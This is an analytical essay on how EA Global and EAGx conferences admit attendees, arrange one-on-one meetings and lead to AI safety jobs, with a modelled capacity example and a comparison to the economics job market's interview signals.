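The share falls below 80% once *u* is greater than 192.5 + *s*/4. With 500 extra suitable people, this takes about 318 extra unsuitable ones.

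| Extra suitable people | Extra unsuitable people that bring the suitable share below 80% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 193 |
| 500 | 318 |
| 1,000 | 443 |
| 2,000 | 693 |

The 318 people would be about a hundred at each of the three conferences. A few popular posts on social media might bring that many, so CEA's worry is reasonable. Attracting more good people offers limited protection because, as the table shows, every four of them make room for only one more unsuitable person.

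However, 80% is not a special threshold. At that level, a suitable attendee who starts a conversation at lunch has a one-in-five chance of a poor match, and she can still use profiles to choose whom to book meetings with. The conferences would also have 500 more people worth meeting, a rise of 17%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a poor match at lunch matters, and above all on whether senior people would stop coming as a result.

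Assuming perfect reviewers also overstates the benefit of selective admission. Suppose instead that one in ten of the people CEA approved was unsuitable and that half of those it rejected were suitable. Then 90% of the people admitted would be suitable, and admitting all 3,460 applicants would lower that share to about 84%. This is a drop of 6 points, compared with 16 if reviewers were perfect. The less accurate the reviewers are, the less admitting everyone would lower the share of suitable attendees, so Alexander's doubts about spotting promise bear directly on CEA's defence.

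CEA could replace these guesses with data. It could admit a random half of the applicants it would otherwise narrowly reject, excluding anyone with a record of bad behaviour, and ask the people who met them to rate the conversations without knowing who had been admitted this way. That would show how much the bar adds at the margin, but not who would come without one. To learn that, CEA would need to open registration at one conference, still collect the usual application answers, and have reviewers score them afterwards. It would also need to compare how many senior people accepted invitations to that conference and to a similar one that kept the bar. A survey of people who considered applying but didn't would give a rough estimate of how many people the bar deters.

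### People who stay away without a rejection

In 2024, the number of approved people who stayed home for lack of money may have been about the same as the number CEA's reviewers rejected. CEA said in the comments on IvanB's post that 216 people cancelled their tickets that year because they couldn't afford to attend, about 30% of all cancellations. By another count, 360 people approved for the Bay Area or London conference didn't come after CEA refused them travel support.

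The two figures shouldn't be added together, because someone who cancelled after CEA refused her travel money could appear in both. The 360 also includes people who stayed away for other reasons, and leaves out Boston. CEA guessed that lack of travel funding kept away a number "in the hundreds", and the data don't support a more precise estimate. CEA said it would consider spending more on travel if it had the money, but ticket sales covered only about 16% of its budget in 2024.

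CEA had heard from people in its core audience who didn't apply because they doubted that their attendance was worth what CEA would spend on it. It asked them to leave that judgement to the organisers. Alexander's worry about taking a student's place was similar, but CEA's assurance that places weren't scarce wouldn't have helped people who were worried about the expense.

Visas add another filter, because CEA holds EA Global in the United States and Britain. The physicist from Warsaw can visit either country without a full visitor visa, but an applicant from Lagos needs one for each. She has to pay a fee, show that she intends to go home, and wait for a decision from an official who hasn't read her application to CEA. Many people can attend an EAGx in Abuja or Mexico City without going through this, but fewer employers from London and San Francisco will be there. There seems to be no public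 count of approved applicants who missed an EA Global because of a visa.

There is more evidence that people believe the bar is high, though the numbers are no better. In the 2022 discussion, one woman wrote that she hadn't applied for years because she assumed CEA wouldn't want her. She had led a discussion at EA Global in 2018 and had recently won a second prize in the forum's writing contest. When CEA published the 84% figure, some readers said they had thought it was much lower. But CEA has heard only from people interested enough to comment, and it can't separate the effect of this belief from the other causes of the fall in applications after 2022.

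The same difficulty applies to the movement's reputation. EA Global received about a third fewer applications in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. Some people surely wanted nothing more to do with a movement that had celebrated Bankman-Fried. But less travel money was also available after 2022, and applications kept falling in 2024, when the scandal was less recent.

In autumn 2026 the association became a political issue too. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026), a report for the Spanish news agency EFE, described a memo circulating in the White House that attacked effective altruism as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. Official Defense Department accounts had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The secretary of war called the philosophy "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an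 editorial from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times. eNCA reported that the *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult".

Critics had also begun to trace who belonged to the effective altruism movement. In September, DataRepublican announced a public map of the movement's network in a hostile account, *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. A civil servant who works on AI policy, or a researcher who hopes for a government job, might now hesitate to appear on an EA Global attendee list. That would matter to AI safety employers who want to hire people with government experience.

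Nobody has shown that any of this reduced attendance. Robinson's remark about turnout in New York suggests that it didn't, but the remark included no figure, and the White House memo appeared only about three weeks before that conference, when many attendees had probably already booked. Turnout could also have reached a record even if a few dozen officials stayed away. Applications for 2027 will be a better test, if CEA breaks them down by applicants' type of employer.

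## One-on-one meetings: how they are arranged and what they displace

Once CEA has admitted the physicist from Warsaw, she has to find the people who could help her and persuade them to meet her for half an hour. Attendees arrange nearly all meetings themselves on the Swapcard app, and do much of the booking before they arrive. EA Global's *Attendee Guide* (2022), the handbook for that year's San Francisco conference, warned that first-timers often wished they had spent more time booking meetings in advance.

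### From a profile to a follow-up message

The app opens to admitted attendees one to two weeks before the conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism suggests that they list in their profiles what they do, what they want to discuss, what help they can offer and how to reach them. A few bullet points work better than an essay, and a photo helps people find each other in person.

The physicist then looks for people to meet. The app's search is clumsy unless she already knows someone's name, so CEA also gives attendees a spreadsheet of everyone who is coming, which she can filter by cause, expertise or keyword. In San Francisco in 2022, the organisers updated it about once a day.

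According to Swapcard's *How to book meetings*, an attendee requests a meeting by opening someone's page, picking a free slot, choosing a meeting place, and writing and sending a message. She could just ask to connect, but people tend to accept those requests and forget them. An accepted meeting appears in both calendars with her message attached, so the other person can check on the day why she wanted to talk.

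The recipient of a meeting request can also decline it or never answer. Silence is worse for the sender than a refusal, because the app keeps the sender's slot blocked while the request is pending. One attendee quoted in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Avoiding some 1:1 pitfalls at EA Global/x* had sent at least a dozen requests that nobody accepted or declined. If someone the sender particularly wants to meet doesn't reply, *Advice for getting the most out of one on ones* suggests offering a call the following week or going to that person's office hours.

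Most meetings last 25 to 30 minutes. Experienced attendees list the points they want to raise and write down anything either person promises to do. They also block out breaks and the talks they most want to hear, since the app treats all other time as free.

The physicist should follow up by email, because few people open Swapcard once the conference is over. In *How to best prepare to EAG*, an attendee who treats these weekends as part of the job admits to forgetting meetings afterwards and leaving the follow-up to the other person, unless the attendee is the one asking for help. If the policy researcher works the same way, he may not introduce her to the team in London unless she reminds him.

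*Numerical Breakdown of 47 1-on-1s as an EAG First-Timer* gives unusually full figures for one attendee. The author was working unpaid for StakeOut.AI, a new AI safety nonprofit, and went to EA Global Boston in 2023 to have experts criticise its plans. Starting a week ahead, he contacted 93 of the 920 attendees and heard back from 68. Two days before the conference he had 28 meetings booked, and by the end he had held 43.

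Some of the replies he received must have been refusals, so his 73% reply rate overstates how many people agreed to meet. Another 13 people contacted him first, so between 30 and 43 of his 93 approaches led to a scheduled meeting, or about a third to just under a half. That is still a good result for a newcomer with no reputation. He was far from typical, though, since the advice he had gathered beforehand was that people usually have four to ten meetings.

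### Office hours, speed meetings and meetups

Organisers add other formats for people who can't get a one-on-one or don't know whom to ask. In speed meetings, two people talk for a few minutes and then change partners. Themed meetups similarly introduce people who share an interest, such as AI safety, or a home region. Anyone who wants to continue a conversation can book a longer meeting for later in the weekend.

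At an organisation fair, staff stand at tables and answer questions. In 2025, EAGxAustralasia held its fair on the opening evening in place of a keynote talk, having moved it there, and gave each organisation 30 to 45 seconds on stage to say why people might want to talk to it. Hutton and Loughhead's *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* reports that attendees then entered the fair together with a better idea of whom to approach.

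In office hours, one speaker or expert talks with a small group. The name confused some attendees at EAGxNYC in 2023, who expected a queue of private meetings, and the organisers later suggested calling the format "Group Q&A". The organisers had also noted likely mentors and mentees while reading applications, and sent them each other's names. One mentor received a list of 15 people and invited most of them to a joint hour early in the conference. The mentor thought this was a much better use of the time, and had more productive one-on-ones with some of the group afterwards. An attendee at EAGxBerlin managed without the organisers' help, writing a name on a sheet of paper and sitting beside it for two hours.

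EAGxAustralasia also offered to pair attendees as buddies, usually one with more experience and one with less. A third of registrants signed up. Many pairs never met, mostly because one buddy was ill or absent or because the person giving feedback hadn't got in touch. The organisers left each pair to choose a time, and perhaps more would have met if the organisers had put a slot in their calendars.

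### A capacity example

The following numbers are invented, but the size of the conference is close to that of EA Global London. Suppose 1,500 people attend and each has 20 slots. Every meeting uses up two slots, so they can hold at most 15,000 meetings. With *n* people and *k* slots each, the share of all possible pairs who can meet is

(*nk*/2) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2) = *k*/(*n* − 1)

Here that is 20/1,499, or about 1.3%. At a conference the size of EAGxAustralasia 2025, which had 242 people, it would be 8.3%. Choosing well therefore matters more at a large conference, where the physicist has more people worth meeting but can see a smaller fraction of them.

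The limit is much tighter for people in high demand. Suppose 100 of the 1,500 attendees are senior and each take 15 meetings, all with the other 1,400. If those 1,400 each send five requests to senior people, there would be 7,000 requests for 1,500 meetings, and about 21% would succeed. Economists use the term congestion when a few people receive more requests than they have time to accept while others still have free slots.

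If every request has the same chance, about 30% of the 1,400 will get no senior meeting, and almost as many will get two or more. Newcomers' actual odds are probably worse, because senior people also want to meet each other. If each senior person kept five of their 15 meetings for other senior people, only 14% of the requests would succeed.

Meeting requests take little time to send, which makes congestion worse. *5-Minute Advice for EA Global* recommends pasting the same short message to 20 people, which it says takes about ten minutes, compared with an hour for messages based on their profiles. This makes sense for any one person, but if all 1,400 did it and sent a quarter of their requests to senior people, those people would receive the 7,000 requests in the example.

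### Which remedies change the result

The table shows how different changes affect the example. "Places" are chances to talk to a senior person, alone or in a group.

| Change | Requests | Places | Requests that succeed | Places per person asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 | 1,500 | 21% | 1.1 |
| Everyone sends ten requests | 14,000 | 1,500 | 11% | 1.1 |
| The app allows only two requests each | 2,800 | 1,500 | 54% | 1.1 |
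| Meetings last half as long | 7,000 | 3,000 | 43% | 2.1 |
| Each senior person swaps two meetings for an hour with eight people | 7,000 | 2,100 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Another 50 attendees act as senior people | 6,750 | 2,250 | 33% | 1.7 |

Limiting requests more than doubles their success rate but doesn't add any meetings. It could still help, because each senior person would read 28 requests instead of 70 and could choose more carefully. Shorter meetings, group hours and extra mentors do add places. Requiring that everyone have one senior meeting before anyone has a second would not add places, but it would give each of the 1,400 a meeting, with 100 places left over.

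The physicist can improve her odds of getting a meeting by asking less famous people. If the 20 best-known people receive half of the requests, about 9% of requests to them succeed, compared with 34% of requests to the other 80. Someone two years into a job at a testing team may also be more useful to her than the team's director.

Prompt refusals would also help, because they free the sender to meet someone else. In the example, 5,500 requests fail. If the recipients never answer and each request blocks a different slot, the senders lose 5,500 slots, enough for 2,750 meetings among themselves.

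CEA tried several of these remedies at its online event, EA Connect. Two weeks before the event, *EA Connect 2025* (2025) reported more than 3,000 registrations, and CEA expected over 1,500 newcomers. It had recruited about 120 mentors and cut their meetings to 15 minutes. Giving each of 1,500 newcomers one meeting would have taken a little over three hours per mentor, provided their free times matched. CEA warned that some newcomers might not get a meeting.

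It also limited who could ask for meetings. People whom CEA or an EAGx team had accepted for a conference since 2022 could book meetings with each other and approach newcomers. Newcomers could see every profile and message anyone, but CEA directed their formal meeting requests to the mentors, with exceptions for newcomers in senior roles or with jobs to fill. Scott Alexander had proposed a similar compromise for EA Global, in which anyone could register but only people previously admitted could book meetings freely. CEA had rejected that proposal.

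### Chance encounters

All this planning makes it harder to meet people by chance. Several contributors to the *EA Global and EAGx megathread*, where CEA invited suggestions about its conferences, said they wanted more conversations among three or four people. They hesitated to join two people who were talking because they might be interrupting a scheduled meeting. One said small-group conversations at EA Global had been more productive than one-on-ones or talks.

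Someone who had attended three EA Globals made the complaint more strongly in a comment on CEA's guidance. At an ordinary party, they wrote, a person who sees an old friend talking to someone can walk up and meet that someone too, but at EA Global the friend may say they are having a one-on-one. The commenter also wanted to meet many people for two to five minutes each to see whether they had much in common, but found it awkward to leave a 25-minute meeting after two minutes. Scheduled meetings were the main reason they never wanted to go to another EA conference.

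Someone replied that attendees can book a few useful meetings and spend the rest of their time as they like. The veteran answered that one person's restraint doesn't change how everyone else behaves. That seems right, since free time is much less useful for chance encounters if everyone else is in a meeting.

EAGxPrague dealt with this by setting aside time when nobody could book a one-on-one on Swapcard. One contributor to the megathread thought it had worked well. Another called the idea irritating and said they would respond to such a restriction by arranging meetings with a different tool. CEA preferred to mark off areas where one-on-ones weren't allowed. The area at EAGxRotterdam had comfortable sofas next to the food and was almost always full, but at least one attendee in San Francisco never noticed the one there.

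A separate area lets people choose, while a common break also frees people who would otherwise be in meetings. A mixture is probably best for the physicist. She needs planned meetings to reach the few people who test AI models, and unplanned time to meet people she wouldn't know to search for, such as the policy researcher who once shared an office with the head of the London team.

### Talks with fewer people in the room

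Hutton and Loughhead planned EAGxAustralasia on the assumption that fewer than half of the attendees would be in sessions at any moment. They chose to run fewer, better sessions because a nearly empty room discourages the speaker and the audience. Similarly, CEA removed one stage at EA Global Boston in 2024 and spent about $55,000 less on audiovisual services than the year before, roughly the cost of 34 attendees at that year's average. In the feedback survey, only a couple of people said there weren't enough talks or workshops. CEA then planned to run a single main stage at its American conferences in 2025.

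The lack of complaints is reassuring, but attendees wouldn't complain about missing a talk they never knew CEA might have offered. People who care most about talks may also have stopped coming, as the veteran of three conferences had. *5-Minute Advice for EA Global* calls meetings ten times more important than talks, but gives no evidence for the figure.

Few people watch recordings of conference talks, although advocates of meetings often point out that attendees can catch up that way. When the EAGxNYC organisers looked at talks from earlier EAGx conferences on CEA's YouTube channel, most had fewer than 100 views. They then decided against paying for professional recording, which saved more than $5,000, and had volunteers film only the speakers who asked. Someone who skips a talk for a meeting is therefore unlikely to hear it later.

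The veteran's example was an onstage discussion at the 2024 Bay Area conference between Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy. Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire who funds Open Philanthropy, was in the audience, but the room wasn't full because so many people were in one-on-ones. The veteran thought nearly all of them would have gained more from the discussion and had something to talk about with each other afterwards.

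A talk also avoids the capacity limit. A researcher who explains her team's work to 200 people in half an hour would need 100 hours to tell each of them separately. A listener would still have to ask her whether to apply for a job on the team, but the talk can save them both the first ten minutes of a one-on-one.

Better sessions may draw people back from one-on-one meetings. At EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025, the organisers tried a short talk followed by a moderated conversation. James Herbert, who led the team, reports that attendees rated this format 4.93 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for standard talks. The speakers and topics differed, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

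### Tired people and unprepared meetings

The first-timer from StakeOut.AI took meetings from early morning until after nine at night and attended only two or three talks. He ran between the toilets and his next meeting, and drank meal replacements instead of eating dinner. He felt ill after flying home, took a full day off, and was still coughing when he wrote his account. He said he would do it again and estimated at least 80% of the conversations had helped him or his nonprofit. A reader replied that copying him would put most people at risk of burnout.

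EA Global has offered a nap room and a quiet room, and one experienced attendee recommends a break after every four meetings. Attendees' tiredness also affects the people they meet. If a senior researcher yawns, a newcomer can't easily tell whether the yawn means tiredness or boredom with her plan. CEA hears of more problems towards the end of a conference, and one person wrote on a feedback form about "grumpy" people on the Sunday.

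According to guidance from the Centre for Effective Altruism, it is better for a senior person to take ten meetings while a little tired than six at her best, because more people get her advice. But six while a little tired may be better than ten if she becomes far too harsh in some of the ten. This is a reason to be careful with the shorter meetings in the capacity example. Thirty 15-minute conversations take the same time as 15 half-hour ones, but they involve twice as many introductions and strangers' plans to understand.

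Senior people can do harm without being cruel. One attendee described a mentor who used her phone during their meeting and spoke condescendingly. Another received criticism that was mostly useful but delivered so aggressively that it took about half an hour to recover. Others felt that the person they met had tried to push them into changing careers. CEA advises people to ask questions before giving advice, to criticise the plan and not the person, and to remember that someone may have private reasons for a choice.

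The guidance also suggests that anyone who loses patience with newcomers should decline to meet them. This suggestion is tentative, because its author works on community problems and hears more from people who had a bad meeting than from those who couldn't get one. The physicist might prefer meeting a distracted researcher to meeting none, especially if he works for one of the few teams that could hire her.

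Some newcomers also cause difficulties by requesting meetings without giving a reason, which one recipient compared to strangers collecting contacts on LinkedIn. Someone who had sent about ten such requests at their first EA Global said they left the message blank to avoid putting pressure on anyone. Another attendee was happy to meet people just to get to know them, but asked them to say so. One sentence giving the reason is enough for the recipient to decide, and busy people have many requests to decide on at once.

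### The code of conduct and romantic approaches

A one-on-one puts two strangers together, and often one could help the other get a job or a grant. The attendee guide for the 2022 San Francisco conference asked people not to use Swapcard for dating. A later registration form listed requests for meetings "for romantic or sexual reasons" among the behaviour that didn't belong at the conference. The current code from the Centre for Effective Altruism prohibits using the app or scheduled meetings for romantic purposes, which also covers someone who books an ordinary career conversation and then asks the other person out.

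The code also applies at social events associated with the conference. It prohibits sexual harassment and unwanted sexual attention, discrimination, false claims about credentials or professional ties, recording people without permission, and excessive promotion of one's own services. Attendees must stop problematic behaviour at once if someone asks them to. CEA may warn people who break the code, remove them without a refund, or bar them from future events.

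Attendees can take a problem to a community contact person at the conference, or report it anonymously through the event survey or a separate form. In San Francisco, one of the two contact people was a former social worker.

CEA added the dating rule after learning what problems attendees had experienced, some of which its guidance describes. One woman wrote that she had received offers of work or collaboration from people who were asking her out at the same time. This matters in a job market because she couldn't rely on such offers, and a woman in her position might also worry that turning down the date would mean losing the job. Another attendee felt uncomfortable when people she had nothing in common with requested meetings and couldn't explain why. Others described men who touched their hands, arms or shoulders for no reason.

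CEA describes unpleasant one-on-ones as a small minority. It noticed a slight rise in complaints about them one year, which didn't seem to continue at the next Bay Area conference. The quotations in its guidance show that such meetings happen, but the guidance gives no totals, so nobody outside CEA can calculate how often. Some of the quotations come from a survey question about the least valuable experience at the event, which invites complaints, while people who left upset may not have filled in the survey.

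One contributor to the megathread wanted CEA to define breaches more clearly, set out the likely consequences and publish anonymous statistics. A CEA staff member who had often served as a contact person replied that fixed criteria wouldn't work well, because so much depends on the words, the setting, the difference in status between the two people, and whether the person affected wants immediate action or time to think. The contributor answered that examples could still prevent misunderstandings, because someone who thinks a remark is a harmless joke may agree to a ban on harassment without realising it applies to him.

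Both could be right, since CEA could publish examples without treating them as a complete list. It has since given some in its guidance on one-on-ones, which recommends about a metre of personal space, advises against comments on a stranger's appearance, and suggests asking before a hug. Regular statistics are harder to publish. The staff member said that CEA might publish summaries of cases from time to time but not every year, because it had struggled to keep the people in them anonymous.

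Advice and reporting channels can't replace decisions about whom to admit. EAGxNYC's organisers dealt with a few incidents in 2023, most connected with one person. They thought they had acted quickly, but also that more careful checks and communication during admissions might have prevented the problem.

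## From a meeting to a job

The policy researcher's email leads the testing team in London to consider the physicist from Warsaw, but the team still has to find out whether she can do the work. For example, the Safe AI Forum, an AI safety organisation, told applicants for an events associate job with a January 2026 deadline to expect written work and interviews, and possibly a work trial.

A conference mostly affects what happens before such tests. It can change who hears about a job, who applies, and whom the employer thinks of asking. CEA collects examples through surveys it sends three or four months after each EA Global and EAGx, and it published a selection from 2024.

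### Hearing of a role and deciding to apply

At the 2024 Bay Area conference, one attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, learned about the programme from them, applied, and became a research fellow through its selection process. A fellowship is usually a step towards a job rather than a permanent post, but employers take it seriously. *Survey results* (2025), a newsletter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports on the hiring needs of 38 people who run AI safety organisations. Several said that a short course or a fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough background for a job, except in technical research.

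Hearing about a role at an event matters most when no job board lists it. One EAGxAustin attendee heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied. They thought it very unlikely that they would have heard about it otherwise.

Other people know about a job but don't think they would get it. Another attendee of the same Bay Area conference talked to staff of AI safety organisations there, then applied for several open positions. One of the organisations, a small one that helps people enter the field, eventually offered the attendee a job as chief operating officer. The attendee could have learned about the openings from a job board, so the conversations probably helped by giving them a better idea of which jobs were suitable, or more confidence. They still had to compete with other applicants.

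Encouraging people to apply doesn't always help the employer. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction usually have what the employer wants. An employer gains if a conversation leads a suitable person to apply after she had wrongly ruled herself out, but if its staff encourage everyone they meet, it mainly gets more applications to read.

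### When the employer or a partner makes the approach

Sometimes the employer notices the candidate first. At EA Global London in 2024, an attendee who was organising an event on AI governance found another member for the team and also invited someone to apply for an open position. A staff member of a national EA group hired an intern they had met at EAGxNordics.

A candidate who is invited to apply learns that somebody close to the decision thinks she has a chance. Her application may also get a more careful first reading. She still has to pass a work test if the organisation sets one, but a small group taking on an intern may have done most of its assessment in the conversation.

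People looking for a co-founder or a funder often have no vacancy to apply for and no form to submit. A group who met at EAGxUtrecht later launched an initiative to help people set up new projects. An assistant professor of law met a state legislator at the Bay Area conference, and they began working on a bill about liability for harm from AI. The professor also joined the board of a Washington think tank after meeting someone who worked there. A funder can ask for a plan and a budget before paying, but potential co-founders have no standard way to test whether they work well together. They would do well to try a small project together before either gives up a job.

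### Finding out that a path does not fit

A conversation can also persuade someone not to apply. If the physicist learns that the testing team spends most of its time writing software, which she dislikes, she can save herself months of effort. Successif, an organisation that helps people move into the field, estimates that finding an AI safety job takes 6 to 16 months. None of CEA's published stories from 2024 describes someone giving up a plan after a conference, perhaps because such decisions don't help promote conferences or because people don't think of them as results.

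An employer's tests can correct a bad first impression only if the person applies. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* with more than 20 years' experience in public health reported that several people had said former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for work on AI. The commenter disagreed, saying that public health workers often have to make decisions about new problems with too little information.

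The employers 80,000 Hours surveyed also seem to disagree, since they named people with policy experience among the hardest to find. A newcomer who hears such a warning in a one-on-one should ask a few people who hire before acting on it.

### How employers recruit at events

At EA Global, a hiring manager can meet curious passers-by at the organisation fair and answer many questions about one role at once during office hours. If she needs someone with an unusual background, she can book one-on-ones with the few attendees who have it.

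Some events exist mainly for recruitment. *Welcome to July*, a newsletter from the San Francisco group Effective Altruism SF, announced an AI Safety Career Fair and Pivot Summit for 24 July 2026, with workshops and an open floor where candidates could talk to people doing the hiring. Organisations could register if they were hiring "now or in the future", so employers with no vacancy could still look for people to approach later. In the newsletter, the group argued that the field lacks connections between people and organisations more than it lacks motivation or money. The group had an incentive to take this view because it was promoting an event that offered such connections.

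Staff who handle recruitment also speak to groups of would-be applicants. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the announcement of a panel on how to get into the field, lists the head of people operations at FAR.AI and a people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deception by AI models. The Apollo manager came from outside the AI safety community, having worked for a consultancy, an online shopping company and the Singapore civil service. A third speaker ran a three-month residency in Berkeley for early-career people who want to do generalist work. Listeners could learn what these organisations look for without booking a meeting with any of them.

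Conferences are only one source of candidates. In 2026 FAR.AI advertised on the Effective Altruism website for its first in-house recruiter, who would handle five to eight vacancies at a time, from finding candidates to helping with offers. It had more than 40 staff and planned to roughly double within 12 to 18 months, which meant adding two or three people a month, too many to find only at a few conferences a year. Impact Ops, which recruits for other organisations, also advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for someone to find machine learning researchers, policy leads and alignment specialists for AI safety employers.

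Some employers also pay for referrals. The foundation Coefficient Giving offered $5,000 for any referral that led to a hire, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026). An attendee who meets a good candidate at EA Global could earn that money by referring them. Because the foundation pays only if it hires the person, it can welcome referrals without relying on the referrer's judgement.

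Candidates can also reach employers without travelling. People who want to reduce the risks of AI can use an online census to share their details with more than 100 potential employers and co-founders. Someone with an up-to-date LinkedIn profile can complete it in two minutes. An employer could notice the physicist through the census, but she wouldn't learn from it which teams are likely to suit her, as she did from the policy researcher.

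### How much the success stories prove

CEA's stories show that each route can work, but not how often, because CEA chose them to illustrate the impact it hopes to have and only a small minority of attendees answer its follow-up surveys. The surveys also go out three or four months after an event, so if finding an AI safety job takes 6 to 16 months, they miss many of the jobs attendees eventually get.

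Knowing what would have happened without the conference is harder still. Few of the stories cover this, but two attendees gave estimates. One accepted a post as co-director of a national EA group after someone at EA Global London encouraged them to apply, and thought there was a 50% chance they would have applied anyway. Another met a donor who gave about $35,000 to a farm animal welfare organisation, and thought there was only a 5% chance that they would have met otherwise. If the donation depended on their meeting, the conference was worth 95% of it to that organisation, or about $33,000. The gain to charity as a whole could be much smaller, since the donor might have given the money elsewhere.

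A job has a similar complication, because another candidate might have filled it. Let *a* be the chance that the person hired would have applied anyway, *V* the value of her work and *R* the value of what the next candidate would have done. If she would have got the job whenever she applied, the employer's expected gain from the conference is

(1 − *a*)(*V* − *R*)

For the co-director, *a* is 0.5. If the next candidate would have done the job 80% as well, the group gained a tenth of the value of the co-director's work. If the post would have stayed empty, it gained half. The 80% is invented, and these figures leave out what each candidate would have done instead. Still, they suggest why a conference may do more good by finding someone for a job that nobody else could do than by adding one more strong applicant for a popular job. We can't tell from the story about the chief operating officer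 which of these happened.

### Surveys of people who hire

A better test would be to ask a representative group of AI safety staff how they found their jobs. The 38 leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed did recommend going to events and getting to know people, especially in Washington and for jobs at organisations that host events. FAR.AI, which runs alignment workshops, is one such organisation. The newsletter adds that EA Global can be a great way to meet employers. It doesn't give the number of leaders who mentioned EA Global or the share of hires that began at an event.

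In 2023, Justen, Base and Li analysed a survey of experts at AI safety organisations for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead and fund work in effective altruism. The organisers approached 54 people and 19 replied. The questions focused on what talent and infrastructure the field lacked and how it should relate to effective altruism, so the answers can't be used to work out what share of jobs came through events either.

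A leader's advice to attend events is some evidence that events help, but it doesn't show how many hires come from them. Leaders may remember the colleague they met over lunch at a conference better than the five who applied through a form. They also tend to have good networks, which may make networking look more important than it is for most applicants.

A single question about how someone found a job could mislead as well. The physicist might hear of the London team at EAGxBerlin, get an introduction by email, and apply through a public advertisement a month later. She could truthfully credit any of these. A useful survey would ask everyone hired in the past year, including those who had never been to an EA event, how they first heard of the organisation, what made them apply, and whether anyone there knew them beforehand.

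### The economists' January meeting

Academic economists have much more experience of hiring through a conference. *The Job Market for New Economists* (Coles, Cawley and colleagues, 2010) describes how many economics departments around 1970 didn't advertise junior posts, and filled them through word of mouth and letters of inquiry. The American Economic Association (AEA) began publishing a list of openings in 1974, and its annual meeting became the main place for first interviews.

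Candidates for economics jobs applied in the autumn, and employers chose whom to interview in December. The interviews took place in January, in about 600 hotel suites and at 150 tables in a large ballroom. Universities then invited their favourites to campus for longer visits, called flyouts, before making offers. Employers had a candidate's application and letters from her advisers before they met her, whereas at EA Global two people often meet before either has thought about an application.

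Even with everyone in one place, candidates and interviewers had trouble finding each other. In the 1970s, hotels stopped giving out room numbers for safety and privacy reasons. Candidates had to ring the switchboard and hope to catch their interviewers. Interviewers stayed in their rooms waiting for these calls, which interrupted other interviews. The AEA didn't deal with this until 2000, when it gave employers codes to send to candidates in advance and posted the room numbers beside the codes.

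Choosing whom to interview was harder. Candidates applied to about 80 employers each, so an employer could learn little from an application about a candidate's interest in it. One recruiting chair admitted that in 2005 his committee filled all its interview slots after reading half the applications, and never read the remaining several hundred. Hiring departments also passed over strong candidates because they assumed those candidates would go elsewhere. In a survey by the AEA's committee on the job market, 83% of the departments that replied said employers sometimes turned down their students for this reason, even when the department thought the assumption was wrong.

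### Two signals for each candidate

Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each job candidate signal special interest to at most two employers before the employers choose whom to interview. A signal is more believable than a sentence in a cover letter, because a candidate can write "I'm especially interested in your department" in 80 letters but can send only two signals.

Coles and colleagues explain the benefit of signals with an example of two employers and two workers. Each employer can interview one worker, and nobody minds who works where. If both employers choose at random, there is a 1/2 chance that they choose the same worker and the other gets no interview. Suppose each worker first sends one signal to an employer chosen at random. Half the time, each employer gets one signal and interviews its sender, so both workers get interviews. The rest of the time, one employer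 gets both signals, and both employers choose at random again. The chance that a worker gets no interview therefore falls to 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

To see how signals worked in practice, the committee asked candidates in 2007 and 2008 where they would have sent a third one. It also asked some candidates who had sent none where they would have sent theirs. Economics departments that candidates named but didn't signal interviewed them 24.7% of the time. Those that got a signal did so 31.5% of the time, a difference of 6.8 percentage points. The difference varied widely between employers:

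| Employer | Higher chance of an interview with a signal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Liberal arts colleges | 20.9 |
| Other economics departments | 3.2 |
| Departments in towns of under 50,000 people | 15.2 |
| Departments in larger places | 1.9 |
| Employers with six or fewer signals | 10.4 |
| Employers with seven or more signals | 3.9 |

Liberal arts colleges, which put more weight on teaching, may doubt that a candidate from a research university wants to come, and a signal helps to reassure them. The figures don't prove that signals caused the interviews, though. Candidates may have suited their first two choices better than their third, and employers might have noticed this without a signal. The committee considered testing this by asking for three signals and deleting one at random, but many colleagues objected to experimenting on people who were looking for work. On the other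 hand, some employers may never have opened the email with the signals. If so, the signals that employers did read helped more than the figures suggest.

Swapcard could let each attendee mark two of her meeting requests in the same way. The marks would help researchers who get too many requests decide which to accept. If the economists' experience carries over, a mark would help less on a request to one of the best-known people, who would get many marked requests. It might help more on a request to a small team that assumes a strong candidate would rather talk to Anthropic.

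### First interviews by video

In 2020 the pandemic forced economists to interview online, and the AEA (2020) published a revised timetable for that year's market. Interviews didn't return to hotel suites afterwards. In *AEA Guidance on the 2023-24 Economics Job Market Cycle*, Rousseau (2023), the association's secretary-treasurer, recommended that all first interviews take place by video. Feedback had indicated that the savings in money and travel, and the greater flexibility, outweighed the loss of richer interaction. Rousseau also asked employers not to hold any interviews during the January meeting, so that candidates and interviewers could go to the sessions. Interviews will be online again for the 2027 meeting, according to the AEA's *ASSA 2027 General Information*.

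Marketing academics had similar complaints about interviews at their own summer conference. In a survey reported by the American Marketing Association (AMA, 2022), one respondent called it highly inefficient for candidates to present the same paper more than 20 times in three days. Another found it stressful and "somewhat weird" to have an interview in someone's hotel room. Respondents gave video interviews the highest average score of any format.

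When economists still interviewed in one place, offers tended to arrive closer together, so candidates were more likely to know their best option before they had to answer. *The re-Americanization of the American Economic Association Meetings* (2024), a blog post by an economist, says that attendance at the meetings once exceeded 13,000 and had since fallen by more than half. The economist met a candidate who had an offer from a teaching college but would have preferred a research post that he might still get. The AEA tries to preserve some of the old system's advantage by asking employers to keep offers open until at least 31 January.

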